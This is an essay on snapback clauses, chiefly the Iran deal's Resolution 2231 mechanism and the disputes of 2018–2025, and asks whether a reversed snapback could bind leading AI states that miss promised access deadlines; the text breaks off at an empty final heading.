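# Snapback clauses and whether they could be reversed to restrict leading AI developers

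## What a snapback is and what reversing one would mean

A snapback clause automatically restores lifted restrictions after a complaint, unless a responsible body decides in time to stop it. The best-known one is in Resolution 2231, which the United Nations Security Council adopted in July 2015 to endorse the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) invoked the clause in August 2025. According to *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026), the E3 maintain that UN sanctions returned on 28 September, while Iran, Russia and China maintain that the sanctions ended permanently three weeks later, when the resolution expired. The dispute was still unresolved in October 2026, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

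A snapback might also be used in a different bargain. Suppose that some states ("excluded states") agree to limit their own AI development. In return, the states that are home to the most capable AI developers ("leading AI states") promise them access to models, computing power or know-how by a fixed date (the "access deadline"). Under a reversed snapback, if the leading AI states did not provide this access by the deadline, the limits on the excluded states would automatically apply to them too.

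Excluded states would have good reason to want a reversed snapback. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on building AI agents that obey treaties, points out that states behind in AI may doubt any promise to share its benefits. They might expect the leaders to break the promise as their lead in capability, and with it in economic and military power, grew large. The promise would then be hardest to enforce when the excluded states most needed it.

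### The four parts of a snapback

A snapback has a trigger, a time limit, a default, and a set of restrictions that return. The trigger is the act, usually a formal notice, that starts the process, and the time limit is how long there is to stop it. The default is what happens if nobody decides anything in that time. In Resolution 2231, the trigger was a notice to the Security Council from a state in the JCPOA, alleging "significant non-performance" of commitments under the deal. The time limit was thirty days, the default was that sanctions relief ended, and the restrictions that would return were those in six older resolutions on Iran.

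Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, breaks the clause down slightly differently, by who may activate it, what standard that party must apply, and how long it takes to have effect. The activator and the standard are both features of the trigger, and lawyers call the right to activate the clause "standing". The activator could be one state, a group of states, an international organisation or an official such as the UN secretary-general. The standard could leave the activator complete discretion or allow activation only if a narrowly defined fact is true, and the delay could be anything from zero to several years.

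Resolution 2231 was near the permissive end, since a single state needed only to believe that a serious breach had occurred. Galbraith argues that a clause of this kind is lawful if it protects adequately against arbitrary use, and that this one did so "with little room to spare". A 1999 Security Council resolution on the Taliban was near the other end. Certain sanctions would stop once the secretary-general reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden to a country that had indicted him. The secretary-general had no direct stake, and the handover either had happened or had not. An access deadline looks more like the Taliban case than the Iranian one, at least on paper. Whether a developer opened a model to a named country by a named day is fairly easy to check, although the two sides could still argue over whether the access was good enough.

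A delay between activating a snapback and its taking effect could lead the restricted party to speed up. Galbraith imagines a clause that withdraws permission to use force sixty days after activation, and notes that the states using force might escalate sharply to finish in time. An AI developer that expected a limit on training to take effect in a month would have a similar reason to hurry.

### Why an ordinary vote is unreliable

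The default largely determines the outcome because of how the Security Council votes. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, any non-procedural decision needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A permanent member can abstain without blocking a draft, as the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains, but its vote against a draft is a veto. A draft therefore fails if it gets fewer than nine votes in favour or if any permanent member vetoes it.

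North Korea is the clearest example of what this does to a threatened restriction. In December 2017 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, which capped North Korea's imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year. The resolution also provided that the Council "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum" if North Korea launched another missile of intercontinental range.

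By late May 2022 North Korea had launched six such missiles that year, by the American count, and the United States proposed a resolution to tighten the sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022) records that thirteen members voted for the draft, but it failed because China and Russia voted against it. The American ambassador had correctly argued that the Council could honour its earlier decision only by adopting a new resolution. That requirement was the weakness of Resolution 2397. It had a trigger and named a type of restriction, but it had no default that would take effect without another vote, so China and Russia could block in 2022 what they had voted to threaten in 2017. The Council had also not settled how far the petroleum cap would fall, so even an automatic clause would have had no figure to apply.

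The JCPOA's negotiators had foreseen this kind of failure. If Iran broke the deal, the Council could in theory impose sanctions again, but the states most worried about Iran could not count on having the votes. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association gives the same explanation in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), saying that the negotiating powers feared a veto by one of the five permanent members.

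They solved this by changing the question the Council would vote on. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, call the result a "mirror image" of ordinary practice. Ordinarily, a member proposes reimposing sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto the proposal. Under Resolution 2231, the Council would instead vote on a draft to continue sanctions relief, so a single veto or too few votes would bring the sanctions back. In September 2025, the draft won only four votes, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025).

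A veto preserves whatever will happen if the Council does nothing, so it can keep sanctions in place as well as prevent them. Galbraith borrows the term "reverse veto" from the legal scholar David Caron for a permanent member's power to keep an existing resolution alive, and gives the example of Iraq, where the United States prevented any lessening of sanctions after the first Gulf war. A snapback changes what happens when the Council does nothing. Anything outside the automatic part still depends on the usual vote. In September 2026, Russia and China blocked an American proposal to keep UN experts monitoring the Iran sanctions (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

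The United States and China both have advanced AI developers and permanent seats on the Security Council. If an AI agreement required the Council to vote on restrictions after one of them missed an access deadline, that state could veto the restrictions. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement. Sanctions fall under a different chapter, so the accused state could vote on them. An AI agreement need not run through the Security Council, but any body in which the leading AI states could block a decision would have the same problem. To avoid it, the parties would have to agree in advance on what happens by default if one of them misses a deadline.

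### Restoring a rule and extending one

Copying the Iranian clause would not be enough, because that clause brought back rules that had already applied to Iran. Resolution 2231 terminated the six older resolutions, and its snapback provision, as Galbraith describes it, could terminate that termination. The older resolutions would then apply again "in the same manner as they applied before", so nobody would have to draft new sanctions or decide how severe they should be.

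A leading AI developer may never have been bound by an international limit on training or releasing models. If so, removing its privileges would not restore an earlier restriction, and a reversed snapback would have to impose one for the first time. In this respect the clause would resemble the petroleum threat against North Korea more than the Iranian snapback. Unlike that threat, it would have to specify the restriction and include a default when it is signed.

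A reversed snapback would be harder to draft than it sounds, because the limits that excluded states accept may not transfer well to leading developers. A state with no large data centres gives up little in the short run by accepting a ban on training any model above a certain amount of computing power, but the same ban could stop a leading developer's main line of work. A ban on training new models would also leave the developer with the models it had already trained, which might be most of its advantage. Applying the same limits to everyone could therefore be ruinous or nearly harmless to the developer, depending on how the drafters defined them.

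The other difference is consent. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected in 2015 that the snapback set a precedent for defeating the vetoes of all five permanent members, especially that of the United States. Sievers and Daws reply that the clause was part of a substantive resolution, which any of the five could have vetoed, and that any similar clause in future would also need all five not to veto it. They add that the Council could not avoid a veto by calling such a clause procedural, because only an amendment to the Charter can reduce the veto power.

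I find nothing wrong with the legal point, but it has an awkward consequence for a reversed snapback.

The reply seems right as law, but it creates a problem for a reversed snapback. The permanent members accepted the Iranian clause knowing that its restrictions would fall on Iran, whereas leading AI states would have to accept in advance a clause aimed at their own developers. Galbraith observes that hesitant states are more willing to enter a commitment they can easily leave. A reversed snapback would similarly reassure the excluded states, but it would make signing less attractive to the leading AI states.

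### Three results of a missed promise

When a stronger party fails to deliver, an agreement can release the weaker party from its own obligations, allow it to retaliate, or restrict the party that failed. These responses differ in who bears the burden, though people often call all three "consequences" for a breach.

Release is the most familiar and the mildest of these outcomes, but even it can lead to an argument about procedure. After the United States left the JCPOA in 2018, Iran complained that the E3 had failed to deliver the economic benefits the deal promised (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). About a year after the withdrawal, Iran began to cut back its own nuclear commitments. The E3 rejected Iran's justification, arguing that Iran had not first exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. Sedehi notes that Iran, Russia and China made the same objection to the E3's snapback in 2025.

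Release from the limits would let excluded states develop AI again, but that freedom could be worth little after years in which others advanced and they did not. Release would also undo whatever safety the limits had provided, since more developers would be working without them. The leading states would keep their lead but lose the benefit of their rivals' restraint, which may not trouble them.

Retaliation goes further because the injured state acts against the other side. *Treaty-Following AI* distinguishes two forms of it under international law. A state may take steps that are unfriendly but lawful anyway, such as cutting diplomatic relations. It may also take countermeasures, which would be unlawful without the earlier wrong, such as imposing economic sanctions that breach a trade agreement. Suspending a treaty obligation can also count as a countermeasure, so retaliation and release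 can overlap. Retaliation is only as effective as the injured state's leverage, which is a problem for weaker states. A country with a large market or a scarce mineral could do real harm to a leading AI state that missed a deadline. A country with neither has the legal right to retaliate but little leverage, so the leading state can decide to tolerate the retaliation and carry on.

A reversed snapback would add a restriction on the stronger side, taking from the leading developers some of the freedom the bargain had left them. It would not depend on how much economic damage the excluded states could inflict, but if the trigger were a complaint, someone would still have to be willing to start the process. Galbraith expects holders of such triggers to use them rarely, because activation has political drawbacks and the threat may be more useful than the act. Excluded states that still hoped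 to receive the promised access would probably be more reluctant than the E3 were.

No AI treaty with a reversed snapback is in force. The Council of Europe (2026) calls its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. Agreements that would trade limits on AI for a share of its benefits are still only proposals.

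## The snapback clause in the Iran deal, and why it worked in one direction

There is no AI treaty to study, so the closest working model is the 2015 Iran deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Its parties were Iran, the European Union, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Paragraphs 36 and 37 set out how the parties should try to settle a complaint among themselves. Paragraphs 10 to 15 of Resolution 2231 cover what the Security Council does with a complaint they cannot settle.

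### From a complaint to a notice

A complaint went first to the Joint Commission, which included all the parties. If the Commission didn't resolve it, any party could take it to the foreign ministers. Either side could also ask for a three-person Advisory Board to consider the complaint, alongside the ministers or instead of them. Each side chose one member, and the third was independent. The table combines these stages with the Security Council's, which come from the resolution's text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

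| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The Joint Commission tries to settle the complaint | 15 days, longer if all agree |
| Foreign ministers, an Advisory Board, or both consider it | 15 days, longer for the ministers if all agree |
| The Joint Commission considers the Board's opinion | Up to 5 days |
| The complaining state notifies the Security Council | No deadline |
| Any Council member may table a draft continuing sanctions relief | 10 days from the notice |
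| If none has, the Council's President tables one and puts it to a vote | 30 days from the notice |
| If no draft passes, the old resolutions apply again | Midnight GMT after the thirtieth day |

Without extensions, sanctions could return 65 days after the first complaint, and no neutral body had to find a breach. The Advisory Board's opinion was non-binding. If the complaining party was dissatisfied with the outcome and itself judged the problem to be significant non-performance, it could stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

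Extensions needed consensus, so the accused party could not drag out the process alone. But the deal set no limit on the number or length of extensions, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) points out. The E3 lodged a complaint about Iran on 14 January 2020. Ten days later the EU's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the Joint Commission, announced that the parties agreed on the need for more time, according to EEAS's *Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM)*, a chronology from the EU's diplomatic service. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* dates the indefinite extension of what had been a fifteen-day stage to 4 February.

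Russia argues that the process never began. The Russian diplomat Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, complains that paragraph 36 leaves out when its time limits start, which days count towards them and how a dispute moves from one stage to the next. He adds that the Joint Commission never decided to activate the procedure. Paragraph 36 does have these gaps, but it lets a party refer an issue without the Commission's permission, and the coordinator treated the E3's letter as starting the process.

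### From the notice to the return of sanctions

Only a state could send the notice, which ruled out the European Union. Under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, the notice was to describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier stages. In paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, the Council only "encourages" the parties to use them. Polyanskiy treats the earlier stages as a condition of any valid notice, which fits paragraph 37 better than paragraph 10.

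The President's duty to table a draft protected Iran in practice, although it looks like a way to stop the Council from avoiding the question. If nobody tabled a draft, the sanctions would return without a vote. The duty guaranteed the supporters of sanctions relief at least one vote on keeping it.

If no draft passed, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 would apply again. Four of them had imposed sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Resolution 2231 had also terminated a seventh, Resolution 2224 of 2015, but paragraph 12 does not list it among those that return.

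Paragraph 12 would also cancel parts of Resolution 2231 itself, including Iran's channel for buying nuclear-related goods and the resolution's expiry date. The restored sanctions would therefore have no end date. The Council could lift or change them only by an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

Under paragraph 13, the complainant could stop the process and keep sanctions relief in place by telling the Council within the thirty days that the parties had resolved the issue. Iran could not stop the process on its own. After a notice was submitted, it had to either satisfy the complainant or win nine Council votes to continue the relief, with no veto.

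Companies needed some assurance before investing in a country where sanctions could return in about two months. Paragraph 14 of Resolution 2231 assured them that restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed with Iran, provided that the contracts were consistent with the JCPOA, Resolution 2231 and the previous resolutions. Read literally, the reference to the previous resolutions removes much of this protection, because a contract that the old sanctions would have prohibited would not qualify. In paragraph 15, the Council added that it did not intend to harm companies that had done legitimate business with Iran, but its promise not to punish past dealings is subject to the same condition.

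The clause was also temporary. Under paragraph 8, Resolution 2231 would expire ten years after the JCPOA's "Adoption Day", which fell ninety days after the Council endorsed the deal in July 2015. The snapback would therefore lapse on 18 October 2025, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda, unless the sanctions had already returned. Because a notice took thirty days to take effect, it had to be sent by mid-September. The E3 sent theirs on 28 August.

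### How the reversed vote used the veto

The Council would vote on whether to continue relief rather than whether to restore sanctions, which changed the effect of every vote. Sievers and Daws (2020) note in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme* that this gave the elected members some influence too, since seven abstentions would have ended Iran's relief. On an ordinary proposal to reimpose sanctions, seven abstentions would have blocked them.

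A permanent member could run the whole process by itself. It could complain, wait out the dispute stages, send the notice, and then veto the draft that would have kept sanctions relief in place. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *7488th meeting* (2015), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, told members on the day the Council adopted the resolution that if the United States or any other participant believed Iran was violating the deal, "we can trigger a process in the Security Council" to reinstate the sanctions. Germany was in a weaker position than the other five powers because it could send a notice but could not veto the draft.

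The Council had used a milder version of this technique before. Its sanctions committees work by consensus, and some had occasionally treated a decision as adopted unless all the members rejected it, a practice that Sievers and Daws call "negative consensus". Resolution 2231 applied a similar default to the much larger question of whether a whole country was under sanctions. Under paragraph 27 of the resolution, the JCPOA's provisions should not count as precedents for any other state or for principles of international law. Parties to an AI agreement could still copy the voting method, but they could not present the Iran deal as evidence of an accepted rule.

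### Why Iran could not use it against the other side

Paragraph 11 refers to non-performance of "commitments under the JCPOA" without specifying whose, and paragraph 10 lists Iran among the participants. On the wording alone, Iran could have notified the Council in 2018 that the United States was failing to perform.

Triggering snapback over another party's breach would have been self-defeating for Iran. The UN Security Council would have voted on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief, the United States could have vetoed the draft, and the sanctions on Iran would have returned. Those were the only restrictions the clause could restore, whoever was at fault. The implementation plan annexed to *Resolution 2231* (2015) explicitly ties the return of sanctions to significant non-performance "by Iran".

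Iran did have some procedures of its own. If it believed that a remaining sanction was blocking the promised relief, it could raise the matter with the state concerned. Rules from EEAS (2016) gave the two sides thirty working days to consult, a period they could extend. The JCPOA then allowed Iran to take the matter to a working group and, after that, to the Joint Commission.

The JCPOA also set a small deadline for the other parties. The Joint Commission had to aim to finish reviewing the design of Iran's rebuilt Arak reactor within three months. If it was late, Iran could raise the issue through the dispute process, but the delay had no automatic consequences for the other parties.

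Iran's remedy, besides complaining, was to stop meeting its own commitments. Paragraph 26 records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to do so. In the same paragraph, the US administration made a qualified promise to refrain from reimposing sanctions, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". Paragraph 36 let Iran complain about the six powers and let them complain about Iran, but it gave France, for example, no way to complain about the United States.

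### The American withdrawal

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal. In a memorandum, the White House's *Ceasing United States Participation in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, he ordered officials to restore within 180 days all the American sanctions that had been lifted. He accused Iran of twice exceeding a limit on heavy water in 2016 and of publicly refusing to let inspectors into military sites. Much of the rest of the memorandum was about matters outside the nuclear limits, such as Iran's support for armed groups and its part in the wars in Syria and Yemen. UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018) noted that Trump did not claim in his televised address that Iran was violating the deal. He objected instead that its limits on enrichment would lapse after ten to fifteen years.

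The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iran's nuclear sites, and its director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed the day after the withdrawal that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. The United Nations' *Fifth Report of the Secretary-General on the Implementation of Security Council Resolution* (2018) counted eleven IAEA reports since January 2016 that said the same. In May 2018, Iran held 123.9 kilograms of low-enriched uranium against a limit of 300, and 120.3 tonnes of heavy water against a limit of 130, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA*. Amano reported compliance again that November, two weeks after the last wave of American sanctions took effect (Tasnim's *Iran Honoring Commitments under JCPOA, IAEA Says*).

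The UN sanctions stayed lifted throughout, but Iran gained little from this without American relief. Kelsey Davenport told Just Security that the renewed American sanctions ended nearly all the economic engagement with Iran that the deal permitted. Existing contracts fared worse than they would have under the UN clause. The memorandum told officials to shift the cost of unwinding deals "primarily onto Iran or the Iranian counterparty" as far as practicable. Businesses had 90 or 180 days to wind down, depending on the activity, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Sanctions* (2018).

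The United States did not have to file a complaint, convene the ministers or win a vote before withholding the sanctions relief it had promised, and no provision of the JCPOA or Resolution 2231 imposed anything on it in response.

### What INSTEX delivered

European governments opposed the American decision and tried to preserve some of the deal's benefits for Iran. European firms had stopped trading with Iran because they feared American sanctions, as DW's *Europe and Iran complete first INSTEX deal* (2020) reported. In January 2019 the E3 announced INSTEX, a company that would let European and Iranian businesses trade through a form of barter.

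INSTEX did not complete its first transaction until March 2020. It sold about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medication, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. It never completed another transaction. In March 2023, its ten shareholders, all European states, decided to liquidate it.

Europe and Iran blamed each other for INSTEX's failure. In the German Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023), the E3 reported strong demand from European exporters and accused Iran of obstructing INSTEX for political reasons. They said Iran had approved a single deal and then blocked further proposals, according to the Associated Press' *Europe dissolves Iran trade system that never took off* (2023). Iran's foreign ministry spokesman replied that the Europeans had put no money or long-term credit into INSTEX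 and had obeyed the American sanctions, the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune reported. He added that Iran had never counted on INSTEX.

Iranian obstruction could explain why INSTEX completed only one deal, but not why it dealt mainly in humanitarian goods. Under a barter system, Iran had to export something in return for its imports, and European purchases of Iranian oil had ended in May 2019, when the United States cancelled a set of sanctions waivers. Even if Iran had cooperated fully, it would probably have received food and medicine while oil, its main export, stayed shut out.

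It is also hard to say whether the Europeans had broken a promise. The EU had lifted its sanctions as agreed, but European companies stayed away. In paragraph 33 of the JCPOA, the parties agreed to work out measures to give Iran access to trade, finance, energy and technology, but the paragraph set no amount or date. If an AI agreement promised access in equally general terms, excluded states would also find it hard to show that a promise had been broken. A developer could open its service to a country where local banks could not send payment for it or where no company dared to resell it, and still claim to have kept its promise.

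### Iran's reductions from May 2019

Iran waited a year before it responded in kind. On 8 May 2019 its Supreme National Security Council announced an order to stop some of the measures Iran had taken under the deal, and the IAEA noted this with concern. In July 2019 inspectors began to find nuclear activities that exceeded the deal's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2020 Iran lifted the last operational restrictions on its programme. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that Iran told the agency in January 2021 about a new law from its parliament. The next month Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

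Iran defended these steps as the remedy that paragraphs 26 and 36 allowed, and argued that the remaining parties had not done enough to sustain the deal's benefits. Polyanskiy makes the same case, arguing that Iran showed restraint and exhausted the dispute procedure in the year after the American withdrawal, and that it repeatedly offered to reverse its steps if the other side resumed meeting its obligations. The E3 held that Iran had not exhausted the procedure, as the previous section described.

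Iran's argument from paragraph 26 seems stronger than its argument from paragraph 36. Paragraph 26 links renewed sanctions directly to Iran's freedom to stop performing, with no procedure in between, although it records Iran's own statement and does not clearly oblige the other parties to accept it. Paragraph 36 allows a party to stop only after a complaint has gone through the dispute stages unresolved. The only Iranian complaint in the EU's chronology was against the E3 and dates from 3 July 2020, fourteen months after the reductions began. Two weeks later, the coordinator announced that the deadline for resolving that complaint would also be extended.

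The remedy left Iran in a worse position, whatever its legal merits. It did not restore the lost trade, and it created the breaches that the E3 cited in their January 2020 complaint. If Iran had kept complying, the E3 would have had little ground for a complaint, but Iran would have remained under all the limits while receiving only a fraction of the relief. Excluded states in an AI agreement could face a similar choice. If their only response to a missed access deadline were to resume restricted AI work, that breach could draw more attention than the missed deadline.

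### The relief due on 18 October 2023

The next dispute was about Transition Day, the date on which the implementation plan required the EU to lift most of its remaining nuclear-related sanctions. It was set for eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The agency had not reached that conclusion, so the day fell on 18 October 2023.

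A month before Transition Day, the E3 announced that they would keep their measures in place. The UK government's *UK Statement on Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPoA) Transition Day* (2023) says that 84 UN and 112 British listings of people and organisations should have been lifted, along with arms and missile embargoes. Britain moved the UN listings into its own sanctions system, so they stayed in force there after the UN's ended. The EU adopted its decision to keep its measures in place on 16 October.

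The E3 justified this by Iran's conduct since 2019. In the UK government's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023), they said Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 18 times the permitted amount. They said they had tried the dispute procedure and that Iran had twice refused chances to return to the deal. They also said the decision fully complied with the JCPOA and was neither a new sanction nor a snapback, and they promised to reverse it if Iran complied in full.

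Russia rejected all of this. *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's comment* (2023) called the plan arbitrary because the Joint Commission had not discussed it and the dispute procedure had never properly started. Zakharova also argued that the missile restrictions and asset freezes had always been temporary and were not part of the nuclear bargain. Polyanskiy later added that the dates were part of the obligation, since the Council had endorsed the JCPOA "on the timetable established" in it. The coordinator consulted everyone and reported on 6 October that the issue remained unresolved (EEAS, *JCPoA*, 2023).

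Russia's argument about the timetable has some merit, because the plan sets a date for the relief and does not make it depend on Iran's compliance. The E3's better argument comes from paragraph 36, which lets a dissatisfied complainant stop performing its commitments, but it works only if their complaint of January 2020 had gone through the full dispute process. The chronology includes an informal meeting of ministers in December 2020 and long negotiations afterward, but no Advisory Board and no clear end to the open-ended extension.

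Each side had now relied on a right to stop meeting its commitments, and each denied that the other had it. The right was more useful to the E3, because Iran risked the return of UN sanctions when it stopped complying. If the E3 kept their sanctions past the due date, Iran could complain again or reduce its compliance further, but neither step would trigger an automatic penalty against them.

This episode is the closest parallel in the Iranian case to a missed access deadline. The benefit was specific, the date was fixed, and everyone agreed that the E3 had kept the sanctions. The only dispute was whether they had a good excuse.

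### What a two-way clause would have changed

The voting method could have worked against the United States. Suppose that Resolution 2231 had set a consequence for any power that reimposed sanctions without cause, and that the Council had needed to vote to stop it. Iran could have complained on 8 May 2018. Without extensions, the consequence would have taken effect by 12 July, before the shorter American wind-down period ended in early August. An American veto would have let the consequence take effect, because it would have defeated the draft resolution to stop it. Russia or China could also have vetoed that draft, so Iran would not have needed a veto of its own.

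The harder problem is what the consequence would have been, because there were no old restrictions on the United States to bring back. Any economic restrictions would have depended on other countries to enforce them. Davenport points out that the Council has little leverage to make states carry out even binding resolutions. Few states would have wanted to enforce restrictions against the American economy.

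A more practical choice was to end some of Iran's remaining restrictions early. Resolution 2231 kept a UN arms embargo on Iran for five years and missile restrictions for eight. The Council could have agreed in advance that these would lapse if a power withdrew its sanctions relief while the IAEA was still reporting compliance. The United States would not have had to do anything for this to take effect, and it would have lost restrictions it valued. This probably would not have kept Trump in the deal, since he had publicly set a deadline in January 2018 for fixing it or leaving. But it might have given Iran a reason to keep complying, which the actual text did not.

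The negotiators did include a default that favoured Iran. Under paragraph 16, a proposal to supply Iran with nuclear-related goods counted as approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days. But the proposal first needed the backing of a working group of the parties. Without that backing, it failed unless two members referred it to the Joint Commission, which could approve it only by consensus. Each of the powers therefore had a chance to say no before the default applied.

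A two-way clause would have been harder to apply to Europe. If it had required only that the EU lift its sanctions in law, it would not have been triggered in 2019, however little trade Iran received. A clause based on actual trade would have penalized the Europeans for their companies' fear of American law, which they had tried and failed to overcome.

In October 2023 both sides would have been at fault. The E3 had missed a deadline, and Iran had been exceeding its limits for four years, which it saw as a response to an earlier breach by the United States. A pair of automatic clauses with no rule about whose breach came first could have penalised both sides within about two months and ended the deal. To prevent that, the deal would have needed a rule on whether a party that reduces its compliance in response to an earlier breach is itself in breach, and on who decides.

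## The attempts to use it in 2020 and 2025

The United States was the first state to try the snapback, although it had already left the deal. A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to lapse in October 2020, and the Trump administration wanted to keep it. On 14 August the Security Council rejected an American draft to extend the embargo. *What You Should Know about “Snapback”*, by the former American ambassadors Pickering and Luers, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council six days later of significant non-performance by Iran.

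### Whether the United States was still a participant

Only a "JCPOA participant State" could send a notice, and the United States had ended its participation in May 2018. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, the American ambassador to the UN, Craft (2020), argued that the United States could still send one. Paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 names it among eight "JCPOA participants", and Craft treated this as a definition that the Council had fixed in 2015. She wrote that the drafters could have limited the right to states "currently" participating but had not. They knew how to narrow the group, because they had added the word "State" in paragraph 11 to exclude the European Union. She argued that only the Council could change its text, and that no member could do so by leaving a separate political deal.

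Craft compared the label "participant" with "the Malian parties", which a 2020 resolution defined as Mali's government and two coalitions of armed groups. No state could declare that one of the three had dropped out of the definition. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because "Malian parties" identifies particular groups, whereas "participant" describes something a state does and can stop doing.

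Twenty-two international lawyers made a similar point in Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on The United States’ Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020). They argued that the United States had become a participant by joining the deal, that the resolution merely attached rights to that status, and that the United States lost those rights when it gave up the status. They also thought it absurd that the Council would have preserved the rights of a state that had chosen to leave.

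Pickering and Luers thought that what American officials had said at the time was enough to defeat the claim under the doctrine of estoppel, which stops a state from going back on a clear position. The White House had announced that Trump was "terminating" American participation. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, told reporters the same day that the administration was not using Resolution 2231 "because we're out of the deal".

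The objectors had the better reading, but Craft's was not frivolous. It fits the words of paragraphs 10 and 11, which do not address a participant that leaves and later wants to use the clause.

### Why nothing came back in 2020

All of the Council's fifteen members except the United States and the Dominican Republic wrote to its president to oppose the American move, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). The E3 (2020), who were among the thirteen, argued that the United States had stopped being a participant when it withdrew.

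On 25 August Russia asked Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, what it would do about the notice. Ambassador Dian Triansyah Djani replied that one member had "a particular position" and that many others disagreed. Since there was no consensus, he said he was "not in the position to take further action", as quoted in Iran's *Letter dated 19 September 2020* (2020). Niger took over the presidency in September and stood by his answer, as The Jakarta Post's *UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move on Iran* (2020) reported.

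The United States considered the Council president's refusal irrelevant. Craft had written that the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue relief, whether or not anyone proposed one. On 19 September Pompeo announced that virtually all UN sanctions had returned, and the United States threatened to penalise countries that did not enforce them, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*.

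Secretary-General António Guterres did not go along with this. His staff normally help to set up sanctions committees and expert panels and keep the blacklists online. He told the Council that he would do none of this "pending clarification by the Security Council", according to CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington*. Clarification was unlikely, because the United States could have vetoed any resolution declaring its notice invalid. The uncertainty favoured Iran, because inaction left the sanctions off.

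The objectors also benefited from having no vote. Proposing a resolution to continue sanctions relief would have implied that the notice was valid, and the United States could then have vetoed the resolution.

Resolution 2231 stopped any one member from blocking the return of sanctions, but it did not specify who would decide whether a notice was valid. In 2020 that decision fell to two monthly presidents and the secretary-general, and all three were guided by how many members objected.

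### The extension offer and the notice of August 2025

Five years later the E3 could still send a notice, but that right would lapse on 18 October 2025. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had suspended inspections. In July the E3 offered Iran one limited extension of the clause. The E3 (2025) later wrote that, in return, Iran would have to resume direct talks with the United States, comply again with its inspection obligations, and address its stock of highly enriched uranium. In a letter to the UN on 8 August, the E3 (2025) set the end of the month as the deadline.

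The E3 were asking for concessions in return for an extension that would have kept Iran under threat of sanctions for longer. Iran (2025) insisted that Resolution 2231 expire on time and accused the E3 of using the snapback as leverage. The expiry date made compromise harder, because Iran would be free of the clause in a few weeks if the E3 did not act, and the E3 would lose their only automatic remedy.

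Russia proposed a different extension on 24 August. Its first draft would have prolonged the deal and the resolution until 18 April 2026 and suspended substantive Council discussion of them in the meantime. Western members objected that this would stop the E3 from using the snapback, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). China became a co-author, and the two countries dropped the suspension. The revised draft still required nothing of Iran, and the Western members stayed opposed.

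On 28 August the E3's envoys to the UN passed on a notice from their three foreign ministers (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*). The ministers wrote that each country was acting individually as a participant state, which matched the singular wording of paragraph 11. They cited an IAEA report from May that put Iran's enriched uranium at 8,413 kilograms, including 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. The 60 per cent stock was over nine times the amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. The ministers also listed banned enrichment at the Fordow site, work on advanced centrifuges, excess heavy water and the end of the deal's monitoring.

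### The votes and the return of sanctions

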